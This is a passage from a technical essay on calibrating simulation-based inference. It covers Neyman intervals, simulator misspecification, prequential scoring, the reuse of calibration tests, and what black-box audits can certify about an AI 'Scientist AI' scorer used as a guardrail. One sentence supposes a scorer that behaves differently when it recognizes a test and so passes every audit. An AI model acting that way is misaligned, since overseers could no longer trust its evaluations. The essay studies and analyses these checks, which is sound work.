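A good prior still shortens the intervals on average. If θ does come from N(0, 1), the Neyman intervals from the exact posterior have an average length of 2.81, compared with 3.29 for the standard interval. In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) prove that when the training and target distributions match, no other regions with the same guarantee are smaller on average.

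Masserano and colleagues applied the construction to muon energies, using 886,716 simulated patterns of the energy that muons leave in a detector. Intervals of one standard deviation around a network's predictions had too much coverage at some energies and too little at others. The Neyman intervals had the intended 68.3% coverage at all energies and were shorter on average.

These guarantees weaken when the analyst has to estimate the cutoffs. Dalmasso and colleagues prove that the coverage error shrinks to zero as the number of calibration simulations grows, at a rate that depends on the regression. With a finite number of simulations, they have to assume that the cutoffs vary smoothly with θ. If the regression smooths so heavily that it returns the same cutoff for every θ, and the calibration parameters come from the prior, the interval in the running example is again y/2 ± 1.16, which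 has 25% coverage at θ = 3.

The analyst can check for this by simulating a third batch and regressing hits and misses on θ. *Amortized Simulation-Based Frequentist Inference for Tractable and Intractable Likelihoods* (2023) suggests accepting the regions if coverage near the estimated parameters is within, say, 10% of the intended level, which is a loose standard for a 95% region. Running 1,000 simulations at one plausible value of θ estimates coverage at that value with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and needs no regression.

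### When the simulator is wrong

Neyman regions still depend on the simulator. Suppose the real instrument in the running example adds a constant 2 to every reading and the simulator omits this shift. The exact posterior still passes every check on simulated data, but on real data its 90% intervals contain the true parameter only 59% of the time. The standard interval contains it only 36% of the time, because it has no prior to offset part of the shift.

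*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of misspecification. The simulator may be unable to represent the real mechanism, the prior may give little probability to the parameters the data support, or the observation may be unlike any of the training simulations.

Neural estimators can add a further error when they extrapolate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) reports that neural and MCMC posteriors were essentially equal when the simulator was correct but disagreed considerably when it was wrong. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that, with enough data, the MCMC posterior still concentrates on the parameter value whose simulated data are closest to the real data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But *Flow Matching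 Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this value is often of little use when θ is a physical quantity with a true value.

#### Detecting the mismatch

As in model comparison, the tester can check whether the real data look unusual among the simulations. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025) compress maps of 256 × 256 pixels into 40 numbers and train a flow to estimate how common each set of numbers is. They repeat this at different levels of smoothing to find the scales at which a simulator fails. The method detected differences between three sets of simulations that model processes such as exploding stars differently.

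A mismatch is harder to detect from a single observation. In the running example, 5% of simulated readings fall more than 2.77 from zero. The offset of 2 raises this to 29% for real readings, so a test with this threshold would usually miss the mismatch. Averaging 100 readings from different objects would reveal a mismatch, but not whether the instrument is off by 2 or the objects' parameters are centered on 2.

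Some simulator errors don't change the distribution of readings, so comparing real and simulated readings cannot detect them. For example, if the real reading falls as θ rises, so that y comes from N(−θ, 1), real and simulated readings both follow N(0, 2), yet the 90% intervals contain the true parameter only 54% of the time. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an effect missing from the simulator can look just like a change in a parameter. They suggest combining kinds of observation that respond differently to the missing effect and the parameter.

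Forcing simulated and real data to match is therefore risky. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* warns that methods that do this can predict the data better while corrupting the meaning of θ.

#### Using real calibration pairs

A few real observations with independently known parameters can resolve ambiguities that unlabeled data leave open. With 20 such pairs, the average of y − θ estimates the offset with a standard error of 0.22, and a plot of the pairs would make the reversed sign obvious. The analyst could also run conformal prediction on the pairs, but with only 20, the coverage of 90% regions would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

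The best-measured objects tend to be bright or nearby, so they often differ from the target objects, and the conformal guarantee then fails. Carzon and colleagues instead use the Neyman construction, which only requires that parameters and data be related in the same way in both groups. They tested it on stars from a catalog with selection bias. In large parts of the parameter space, the neural posterior's 90% regions had almost no chance of containing the true values, and recalibration brought coverage to about 90% throughout. However, the pairs must cover the whole parameter range, so a handful is not enough.

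Ruhlmann and colleagues use scarce real pairs to correct the posterior. They first train an estimator on plentiful simulations. They then use the real pairs to learn how to convert a real observation into similar simulated ones and how to move the estimator's draws toward the true parameters. An earlier method, RoPE, assumes that a real observation adds no information about θ once its simulated counterpart is known. This assumption fails if, for example, the simulator ignores one of the parameters. The newer method does not make this assumption, and they report better accuracy and uncertainty estimates on artificial and real problems. These results are empirical, so the analyst should set aside some pairs to check coverage.

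### Scoring predictions one at a time

Calibration pairs require parameters that someone can measure independently. A theory written in ordinary sentences may have no such parameters, and nobody can sample such theories from an agreed prior or put them all on a short list. In 1984 Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecasting system only by its successive predictions and the outcomes that followed. He called this "prequential", combining "predictive" and "sequential".

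Before each outcome x_t, the forecaster states a probability for every possible result, using everything observed so far. After n outcomes, the total log score is

S = Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = log p(x_1, …, x_n)

The two sides are equal because multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. The difference between two theories' scores is therefore the log Bayes factor. Computing it doesn't require a simulator, a prior over theories, or independent outcomes.

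The same record allows a calibration test. For yes-or-no outcomes with stated probabilities p_t, the tester computes

Z = Σ(x_t − p_t) / √Σ p_t(1 − p_t)

If the probabilities are right, Z is approximately standard normal over a long record. If a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 80% and only 65 happen, Z is −3.75, which is strong evidence against the forecasts.

Both calculations evaluate a theory by its predictions, so they cannot distinguish between two theories that predict the same observations or assess a theory that has not yet made a testable prediction.

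### Passing a test without knowledge

Calibration on real outcomes is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, as is an estimator that always returns the prior. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process, not even the average rate, can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by choosing some forecasts at random.

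The choice must be random because an adversary who could predict the forecasts could make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. To see how randomizing helps, suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and so far events given 30% have happened too often and events given 40% too rarely. The forecaster now picks one of these two values at random. If the event happens, the record worsens if the forecast was 30% and improves if it was 40%. If it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. With suitable probabilities for the two values, the errors stay small relative to the number of forecasts, whatever the outcomes.

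In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this from calibration to any test that returns a pass or fail after a fixed number of outcomes and passes a true theory with high probability, say 95%, whatever that theory is. A forecaster with no knowledge can pass any such test with essentially the same probability on every possible sequence.

The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities nature was using, they could announce them and pass the test 95% of the time. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without knowing these probabilities, by choosing a theory at random from a suitable distribution. The theorem shows that such a distribution exists, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation.

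Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that, even without a time limit, an ignorant forecaster can pass tests that reject a theory using only the forecasts it has made up to that point. There are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but they also use the theory's predictions about later outcomes, so they require a complete theory in advance.

### Comparing forecasters and restricting theories

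These results concern a single forecaster and a tester who knows nothing about the process. Two 2008 papers, one by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein and the other by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, show that testing several forecasters against each other changes the conclusion.

Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities, P, and a rival announces Q. The ratio Q(x_1, …, x_n) / P(x_1, …, x_n) then averages 1, by the same identity as in the Good check, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the rival randomizes. If the true probability is always 90% or 10% and the rival always says 50%, both forecasters may be perfectly calibrated, but after 20 outcomes the informed forecaster has typically assigned the observed sequence about 1,600 times the rival's probability.

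A correct simulator gives a tester an informed forecaster to compare against. Without a correct simulator, comparative scoring identifies the best of the available forecasters, but all of them may be poor.

The other reply is to limit which theories a forecaster may announce. Suppose a theory must state, in advance, a constant probability for independent yes-or-no outcomes. It passes if the observed frequency after 100 outcomes is within 10 percentage points of the stated value. A true theory passes at least 95% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who picks 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% at random passes at least 20% of the time, and no strategy can guarantee more. Sandroni's argument fails here because the forecaster would have to announce a mixture of theories, and a mixture of constant-probability theories is not itself a constant-probability theory.

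In 2010 Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Weinstein proved a more general result for theories whose parameters can be learned from data. The forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies, and the tester checks that prediction. An informed forecaster passes, but an ignorant one cannot rely on passing.

Researchers have begun to score language models on scientific findings in a similar way. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues introduced BrainBench, which pairs real neuroscience abstracts with copies altered to report a different result. They took the version to which a model assigned higher probability as its choice. The models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts, and were right more often when the difference in probability between the two versions was larger. This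 is evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to text contain information about which findings are true. But it does not show that findings given a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time. A prequential test would require recording the model's probabilities for findings before anyone knew the results.

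## Reusing a calibration test while choosing a model

The error rates of a calibration test hold when the analyst runs it once, on a finished network. In practice, analysts often run the same test throughout development to compare architectures, stop training when the coverage curve looks best, or change the random seed until the ranks look uniform. Each retry increases the probability that a miscalibrated estimator will pass by luck.

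Suppose a tester checks 90% regions on 300 simulated pairs and passes the estimator if at least 260 of them contain the true parameter. An exact estimator passes 98% of the time. An estimator with a true coverage of just under 85% passes about 20% of the time. If the analyst makes ten independent attempts with such estimators, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A pass is weak evidence when the calibration test has been reused over many attempts. Suppose the training method produces either only exact networks or only bad ones, and both are equally likely beforehand. A pass on a single attempt raises the probability that the network is exact from 50% to 83%, but at least one pass in ten attempts raises it to only 53%.

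### Reusing the test simulations

If the analyst keeps the best of the ten bad networks, its measured coverage averages about 88%, although its true coverage is just under 85%. When all ten are tested on the same simulations, they tend to miss the same unusual pairs, so the chance that at least one passes by luck is usually below 89%. But using detailed test results to design the next network can make the measured coverage more misleading than simply retrying does.

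Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, show how large this effect can get. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to any of them, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The training and holdout sets had 10,000 examples each. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same holdout set. Each check of an attribute revealed very little about the holdout set, but the classifier combined the results of many checks.

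Testing the chosen network once on fresh simulations removes this bias. The bias remains if every attempt gets a fresh batch and testing stops at the first pass, because the probability of passing by chance is again 89%.

### Reusing the diagnostic

A second problem is that a network selected by its coverage, or trained with a coverage penalty, can still have faults that coverage does not measure. Fresh simulations cannot solve this problem.

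Suppose the analyst in the running example must choose between the prior-only estimator and one with the right mean but a standard deviation 10% too small. The second estimator's 90% regions have 86% coverage, so selecting by coverage favors the prior-only estimator. This is the wrong choice because the prior-only estimator loses about 30 times as much information, but a fresh coverage test would favor it again.

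Good coverage normally suggests that a network's other properties are good too, because poor training often causes several faults at once. This inference is less reliable once the analyst has searched for networks with good coverage. It is safer to select by the log score on validation simulations and save the calibration tests for the end. In this example, the slightly narrow estimator has the better log score.

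### Choosing the diagnostic after seeing the results

An analyst can also run several diagnostics and report the most favorable one. If a bad estimator has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent diagnostics, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one. Diagnostics that use the same simulations are rarely independent, but the analyst may also have more chances to get a pass by choosing the bins, test quantities and reference points. Fresh simulations don't help if the chosen diagnostic cannot detect the error.

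Pal and Jagannathan (2026), in *VROOM-SBI*, changed diagnostics in this way. Their networks estimate how magnetic fields rotate polarized radio waves on the way to Earth. They trained 20 posterior estimators, covering four physical models with one to five components each. Most of the parameters failed SBC, so they adopted TARP as their main evidence of calibration. Fifteen of the 20 posteriors passed TARP on 500 test cases, and Pal and Jagannathan describe the deviations in the other five as small.

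They give several reasons for the change:

- SBC tests each parameter separately, while TARP tests the joint posterior.
- Correlations between parameters can skew the ranks of a single parameter even if the joint posterior is correct.
- SBC is noisier and more likely to flag deviations that are statistically significant but too small to matter.
- The models with several components list them in a fixed order, which can also skew the ranks.
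- SBC failed posteriors whose TARP curves were close to the diagonal and whose point estimates were unbiased.

The first reason is a good argument for also running TARP, and a significant deviation can indeed be trivial. But the arguments about correlation and ordering are wrong for an exact posterior. Its ranks are uniform for every parameter, even when the parameters are strongly correlated, as long as the analyst orders the true values and the posterior draws the same way.

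Chance doesn't explain the failures either. The 20 posteriors have 225 parameters in total, so exact posteriors would produce about 11 false alarms at the usual 5% level. If SBC also used 500 test cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject only when the cumulative distribution of the ranks was off by about 6 percentage points or more. It seems more likely that many of the posteriors have errors in individual parameters that TARP averages out. In an earlier version of the paper, for example, the simplest model's 68% intervals for the amount of rotation contained the true value in 93% of 200 tests.

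Pal and Jagannathan disclosed the SBC failures and explained their decision, so readers can weigh both results. They could also have settled whether the deviations matter by running several thousand more simulations for testing, a small addition to the roughly four million they used to train each one-component estimator.

### Passing the tests before seeing the result

Gebauer, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *SBi3PCF*, fixed their tests in advance. They used likelihood estimators to infer cosmological parameters from the shapes of about 100 million galaxies in the Dark Energy Survey. To avoid steering the analysis toward an expected answer, they worked "blind". They multiplied the measured ellipticities of the galaxies by an unknown factor and hid the numerical results. They froze all analysis choices and processed the real catalog only after the analysis had passed these tests:

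| Test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TARP on 1,250 simulations | Within two standard errors of the diagonal | Largest deviation 0.7 percentage points |
| Learned likelihood compared with test data | Qualitative | Typical spread about right, with 9 to 12 very poor fits at the corners of the prior |
| Survey data compared with simulations | Qualitative | Within the normal range |
| Results with parts of the data removed | Qualitative | Largest shift 2.2 times the half-width of the 68% interval |
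| Predictions of the removed data | p above 0.01 for the three main parameters | Lowest p-value 0.08 |

Gebauer and colleagues trained 300 candidate networks for each version of the analysis and chose the one with the lowest validation loss. They did not use the coverage test to choose a network, and they made no changes after unblinding.

The tests still have weaknesses. Three of the five criteria have no numerical threshold. TARP is also a weak check on the main parameters if its distances include all nine parameters, as the description suggests. The data hardly constrain five of the nine, so those five account for most of the variation in distance. The matter density and the strength of clustering, which the survey measures best, contribute only 2 or 3%.

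The test simulations also used the same cosmologies as the training and validation simulations. Each set of cosmological parameters produced 28 simulated surveys, of which one was reserved for testing. This overlap may make the results look slightly too good.

The choice of p-value also mattered, because a version that used all the compressed data gave 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01, when the team left out one group of galaxies. They based the criterion on the three main parameters because the learned likelihood is unreliable for two of the other quantities. They say that they fixed all criteria before assessing the blinded results, and they report the low p-value. A dated public record of the criteria would let outsiders confirm this order.

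Blinding prevents a team from choosing an analysis because they like its answer. It doesn't stop them from revising a network repeatedly until it passes the tests, so they also need to limit or report the number of attempts.

### Sealed tests and corrections for repeated attempts

The simplest safeguard is to reserve a set of simulations for a final test and leave them unused until the analyst has chosen a network. The test then has its normal error rates, no matter how many networks the analyst tried beforehand. If the chosen network fails, the analyst needs either new simulations or a correction for repeated testing to test another.

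The usual correction for multiple tests limits false alarms by making each test harder to fail. An analyst who keeps testing networks until one passes needs the opposite correction, which makes each test harder to pass. If the total risk of accepting a bad network over ten tests should be at most 5%, the risk per test should be at most 0.5%.

This correction can work even if all ten tests use the same simulations, as long as the analyst sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. An analyst who reaches the fourth attempt, for example, must have seen three failures, so the test results provide no other information that could shape the fourth network. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper by Dwork and colleagues, gives a more general rule. If earlier answers revealed k bits of information about the test data, the failure probability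 of the next analysis can increase by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Under this rule, ten pass-or-fail answers require a correction by a factor of 1,024.

The table shows how this affects the number of test simulations needed. Here, a network is bad if its 90% regions have at most 85% coverage. The total risk of accepting a bad network is at most 5%, and an exact network passes any single test 95% of the time.

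| Use of the test simulations | Risk allowed per test | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test of the final network | 5% | 470 |
| Up to 10 attempts, stopping at the first pass | 0.5% | 800 |
| Up to 300 attempts, stopping at the first pass | 0.02% | 1,260 |
| Ten pass-or-fail answers, then a final test | 0.005% | 1,420 |

The required number of simulations grows slowly because the correction moves the threshold further into the tail of a normal distribution. But these numbers no longer apply if an analyst looks at a rank histogram, because it provides much more than one bit of information. With ten separate batches of 800, the analyst could examine each failure closely, using up to 8,000 simulations.

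Even 470 simulations can be too many to reserve for testing. At 5,000 CPU-hours each, as in the galaxy-clustering example, they would take about 2.4 million CPU-hours, and the analyst could not use them for training. The burden was much smaller for Gebauer and colleagues, whose 1,250 test simulations were under 2% of their 70,000 simulations. Computing the test posteriors took about three hours for each version of the analysis, compared with two to three GPU-days for the search over networks.

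### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to answer many questions with the same holdout data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles any quantity that is an average of values between 0 and 1, which includes coverage at a fixed credibility level. To use it for calibration, the analyst would keep one batch of simulations for unrestricted use and let a program guard a second batch. For each network, the program

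1. computes the coverage on both batches,
2. checks whether the two values differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise,
3. returns the coverage on the open batch if they do,
4. otherwise returns the coverage on the guarded batch plus random noise.

The noise ensures that replacing any one guarded simulation would hardly change the probabilities of the possible answers. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the analyst from learning enough about individual simulations to overfit to them. With a large enough guarded batch, each answer is within a chosen error τ of the true value with probability at least 1 − β. The guarantee lasts until the number of questions is exponentially large in the size of the batch, or the number of times the two batches disagree is quadratically large in it. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.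 In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

However, the guarantee may be too loose for calibration. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an explicit error bound that is never smaller than T/√β. At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the bound is at least 18 percentage points with T = 0.04, as in the experiments, and at least 4.5 points with T = 0.01, which is almost the whole difference between 90% and 85% coverage. The actual errors may be much smaller, but for a few dozen networks, a sealed test is simpler and gives a more useful guarantee.

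### Preregistered thresholds and failed attempts

An analyst needs far less data to answer questions fixed in advance than questions that depend on earlier answers. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n samples may support exponentially many fixed questions, but only about n adaptive ones with ordinary reuse and about n² with the reusable holdout.

A preregistered calibration test should specify the diagnostics, test quantities, reference points, number of simulations, thresholds and what happens after a failure. This prevents the analyst from choosing a favorable diagnostic afterwards, and the stated error rates apply to the whole procedure. Preregistration requires no extra simulations, but Dwork and colleagues note that it can be burdensome and may limit the analysis. It also cannot make up for a poor choice of diagnostics. The analyst can still report a useful unplanned test alongside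 the planned ones if it is labeled as unplanned.

Reporting failed attempts requires no simulations either. It helps readers judge how much evidence a pass provides, though it guarantees nothing about the final network. In the example with 300 test pairs, ten bad networks would produce exactly one pass and nine failures 27% of the time, while ten exact networks would almost never produce that result. Reporting only the pass would hide strong evidence that the training method does not work.

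## What black-box checks can certify about an opaque scorer of theories

Sealed tests and fixed criteria are useful only if the tester has cases with known answers. A simulator supplies such cases for parameters and short lists of models, but the tester may have very few for a system that scores theories written in ordinary language.

### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a system, called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. An overconfident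 guardrail could let a dangerous action through.

The posterior probability of each theory is proportional to

2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

where length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down in some chosen language. Ten extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024. The theories would be causal models in mathematics or natural language, so people could read them.

Neural networks would do most of the calculation, because exact answers require summing over everything unobserved. To find the probability that it rained given that the grass is wet, for example, one has to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine may also have to estimate the likelihood, P(data | theory). They note that this would favor theories that are easy to compute with, since the network would tend to underestimate the likelihood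 of the others. Favoring such theories can be useful, as when chemists use approximations instead of the full equations of quantum physics. But a correct theory could also get a low score because it is hard to compute with.

They discuss two ways in which training can fail:

- The system may miss a good theory entirely. They would give it all existing human theories as candidates, but they say that only trying every possible theory could guarantee that it misses none.
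- The system may find roughly the right theory but get the details or the probability slightly wrong. They would estimate the size of such errors, put confidence intervals around the probabilities and set more cautious thresholds for the guardrail.

Errors should shrink with more computation, because the training objective has a single optimum at the correct posterior, but a tester can't infer from this how large the errors are in any particular network. The confidence intervals are estimates too, so the tester would have to check their coverage.

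### The proposal in 2026

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that in September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million to the project and Germany committed €100 million.

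*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the design. Its Predictor estimates the posterior probability of natural-language statements. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that a claim isn't treated as a fact just because many people repeat it. The paper lists requirements for converting text into this form but gives no finished algorithm. Its claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation.

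LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, highlights its safety theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share.

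The 2026 paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, harm requires 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If each had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10^(−20,000). According to the paper, these numbers are only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence matters because errors in a neural network often share a cause. If a single fault with a 1% probability produced all 10,000 errors, the probability of harm would be 1%.

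Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors can refute the claim that R is small, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that searches alone cannot establish it. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which are the errors calibration tests are meant to detect, so a scorer could satisfy the theorem and still give an important theory a badly wrong probability.

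### Why a readable theory can have an unreadable score

A theory's text shows its content and length, but its posterior probability also depends on its likelihood and on all the competing theories.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, rain wets the grass 90% of the time, and the grass is wet on 10% of dry days. If the grass is wet, the probability that it rained is 69%. If sprinklers wet the grass on 40% of dry days instead, the probability is 36%. The statement "it rained" is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from reading it which probability is correct.

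Small errors in a learned likelihood also compound across observations, as with the ratios at ATLAS, and reading the theory's text would not reveal them.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", although a user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. The 2026 design can return the intermediate statements behind an answer. A reader can then follow the argument, but the same network assigns each step's probability. Training would penalize steps with inconsistent probabilities, which should remove some bad arguments, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

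### The form of a certificate

The strongest guarantee from black-box tests is a statement about averages. Suppose a scorer gives each claim a probability p, and let x be 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. To certify the scorer, the tester

1. freezes the scorer,
2. chooses a distribution D of test claims,
3. chooses K groups of claims, such as all claims in biology or all claims with a stated probability above 95%,
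4. draws independent claims from D and finds out whether each one is true,
5. computes the average of x − p in each group.

Let Ê_k be the measured average in group k, E_k the true average over all claims in that group under D, and n_k the number of tests in the group. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then says that with a confidence of at least 1 − δ,

|E_k − Ê_k| ≤ √(2 ln(2K/δ) / n_k) for every group k

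The table gives this margin in percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Number of groups | 50 tests per group | 1,000 tests per group | 10,000 tests per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 58 | 13 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 19 | 5.9 |

More specialized formulas give smaller margins, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1. But any such certificate depends on the distribution, the groups and the number of tests. It can cover many groups with only slightly wider margins, provided the tester fixes the groups in advance, but it does not rule out errors that cancel within a group.

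A tester who has a simulator can satisfy all these conditions for a posterior estimator. The prior and simulator define D, the test quantities correspond to the groups, and only computing time limits the number of tests.

The 2026 paper defines a similar property for the Predictor, called epistemic caution. With ρ = 0.1, a failure is a question to which the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the exact posterior is above 10%. The Predictor is (ρ, ε)-cautious if at most a fraction ε of the questions are failures. Bengio and colleagues prove that the fraction of failures goes to zero with enough training, but they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all questions in use, which almost immediately implies caution. They also note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident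 on rare questions.

A tester who knows only which claims are true cannot measure epistemic caution directly. Suppose a scorer gives a probability of 96% to each claim in a group. The correct probability is 100% for three quarters of them and 84% for the rest. The scorer is perfectly calibrated on this group, but a quarter of its answers are failures by the paper's definition. The tester would need the exact posterior, or a way to separate the two kinds of claim, to find these failures.

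### Applying the conditions to theories

#### No agreed distribution

There is no standard way to draw a random theory. The tester could use published theories, users' questions, or the prior based on length. That prior depends on the language used to express theories. If a theory takes 20 more bits to express in one language than in another, its prior probability is about a million times lower in the first. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question.

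A scorer's measured error rate can depend heavily on the choice of test distribution. Suppose a scorer makes serious errors on 1% of established theories and 20% of new ones. Its overall error rate is 2.9% if 90% of the test theories are established, and 18.1% if 90% are new. Both figures are correct, so readers can learn very little from a certificate that omits its test distribution.

#### Few resolved cases

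Scientists rarely settle whether a broad theory is true, so a tester has few resolved theories to check the scorer against. With 50 of them, the margin in the table is 38 percentage points even for a single group. The theories may also depend on one another. If the 50 come from five fields, and one assumption in each field determines whether all its theories are true or false, the tester has closer to five independent cases. Resolved theories are also likely to be easier than open ones, and the scorer's training data may have included the answers.

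Predictions resolve more often than theories. But a good prediction record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass many tests of a single record.

Another option is to test the scorer on artificial problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares language models' beliefs about competing hypotheses with a Bayesian calculation. The tester can generate as many reference answers as needed, but the results certify the scorer only on artificial problems.

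*From Prompts to Posteriors* also tests whether the models' probabilities are coherent by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a scorer gives 60% to a theory and 60% to its negation, someone who trusts these numbers would pay $1.20 for two bets that together pay $1. The test doesn't require knowing which theories are true, so it can cover open theories. But a scorer can pass while giving 90% to a false theory, as long as it gives 10% to the theory's negation.

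#### Shift from test to use

Scientists would use the scorer mostly on new theories. If no kind of theory is more than B times as common in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most B times the error rate in testing. With B = 100, an error rate of 0.1% could rise to 10%. Testing gives no bound for a kind of theory that never appears in it. The 2026 paper assumes that the causal laws behind future events also operated in the past. Even if this is true, people may ask different kinds of questions.

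Selecting theories by their scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a system generates 10,000 theories, of which five are correct, and the scorer gives high probabilities to all five and to 0.1% of the incorrect ones. About 15 theories then have high probabilities, and two thirds of them are wrong. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe a related danger, that a search will find "false treasures" that exist only in an overconfident model. They expect averaging over many theories to prevent this, but the network only approximates that average.

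A scorer that behaves differently when it can recognize a test could pass any number of black-box tests.

#### Rare theories that matter most

Suppose the most important theories have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the test distribution. The chance that 10,000 tests miss all of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

There is another 37% chance that exactly one of the tests includes such a theory, and a single result provides almost no information about calibration. The tester would need to run about ten million tests in total to get 1,000 that include these theories.

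Getting no errors in 10,000 tests doesn't help much either. It establishes only that the overall error rate is below about 0.03%, and a scorer that is wrong about every important theory can still have an error rate of 0.01%.

The tester can test important theories more often, just as importance sampling can draw more samples from the tail. The 2026 paper similarly requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about safety. The extra testing works if the tester can recognize the important theories in advance and find out whether they are true. It is least useful for theories whose importance nobody has noticed or that predict a disaster that hasn't happened.

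### Outside tests, internal access and recomputed scores

#### Relying on outside tests

The case for relying on black-box tests is strongest when the scientific task is narrow. If the scorer only ranks models that a trusted simulator can run, the tester can test as many cases as necessary from the distribution that scientists will use. The certificate then doesn't depend on how the network works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system. It points out that black-box tests work for any type of model and measure how the system actually behaves.

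These are good reasons to require black-box tests, but they don't show that such tests are enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* doesn't settle when auditors need more access. A task stops being narrow when scientists apply the scorer to real data that the simulator describes badly, or to a theory that no simulator covers.

#### Requiring internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than querying the system. It distinguishes white-box access, which lets an auditor examine and modify the network, from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, methods and the developer's test results.

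Their best argument is that an auditor with white-box access can search for failures instead of waiting for random tests to find them. The auditor can calculate how a small change in the input affects the output and follow these changes toward a failure. An auditor who understands the network's internal calculations may also find evidence that a type of failure does not occur, whereas queries can only show that it does. Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything without assumptions. The certificate above does rely on an assumption, which is that the test claims come from the same distribution as the claims in use.

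They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier cannot detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity, this is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers than a set of sample conversations would be. A similar test could check whether a theory's score depends on its author's fame. But the Predictor's training data would include authors and venues so that the Predictor can judge how reliable a source is. Finding this information inside the network wouldn't show whether the network uses it correctly.

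Casper and colleagues concede that thorough analysis of large networks is still an open challenge. With internal access, an auditor can search for inputs that make the scorer extremely confident, but still has to know the correct probability to tell whether that confidence is a mistake. Outside-the-box access may be more immediately useful, because the training data can show whether the scorer had already seen the answers to the test cases.

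Developers may worry that auditors would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze a model remotely without copying it, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements, as in financial audits and nuclear inspections.

#### Recomputing the score

If a theory gives an explicit formula for the likelihood, ordinary software can recalculate its score. Suppose theory A takes 200 bits to write down and has a log likelihood of −1,000, while theory B takes 210 bits and has a log likelihood of −990. The posterior odds for B over A are

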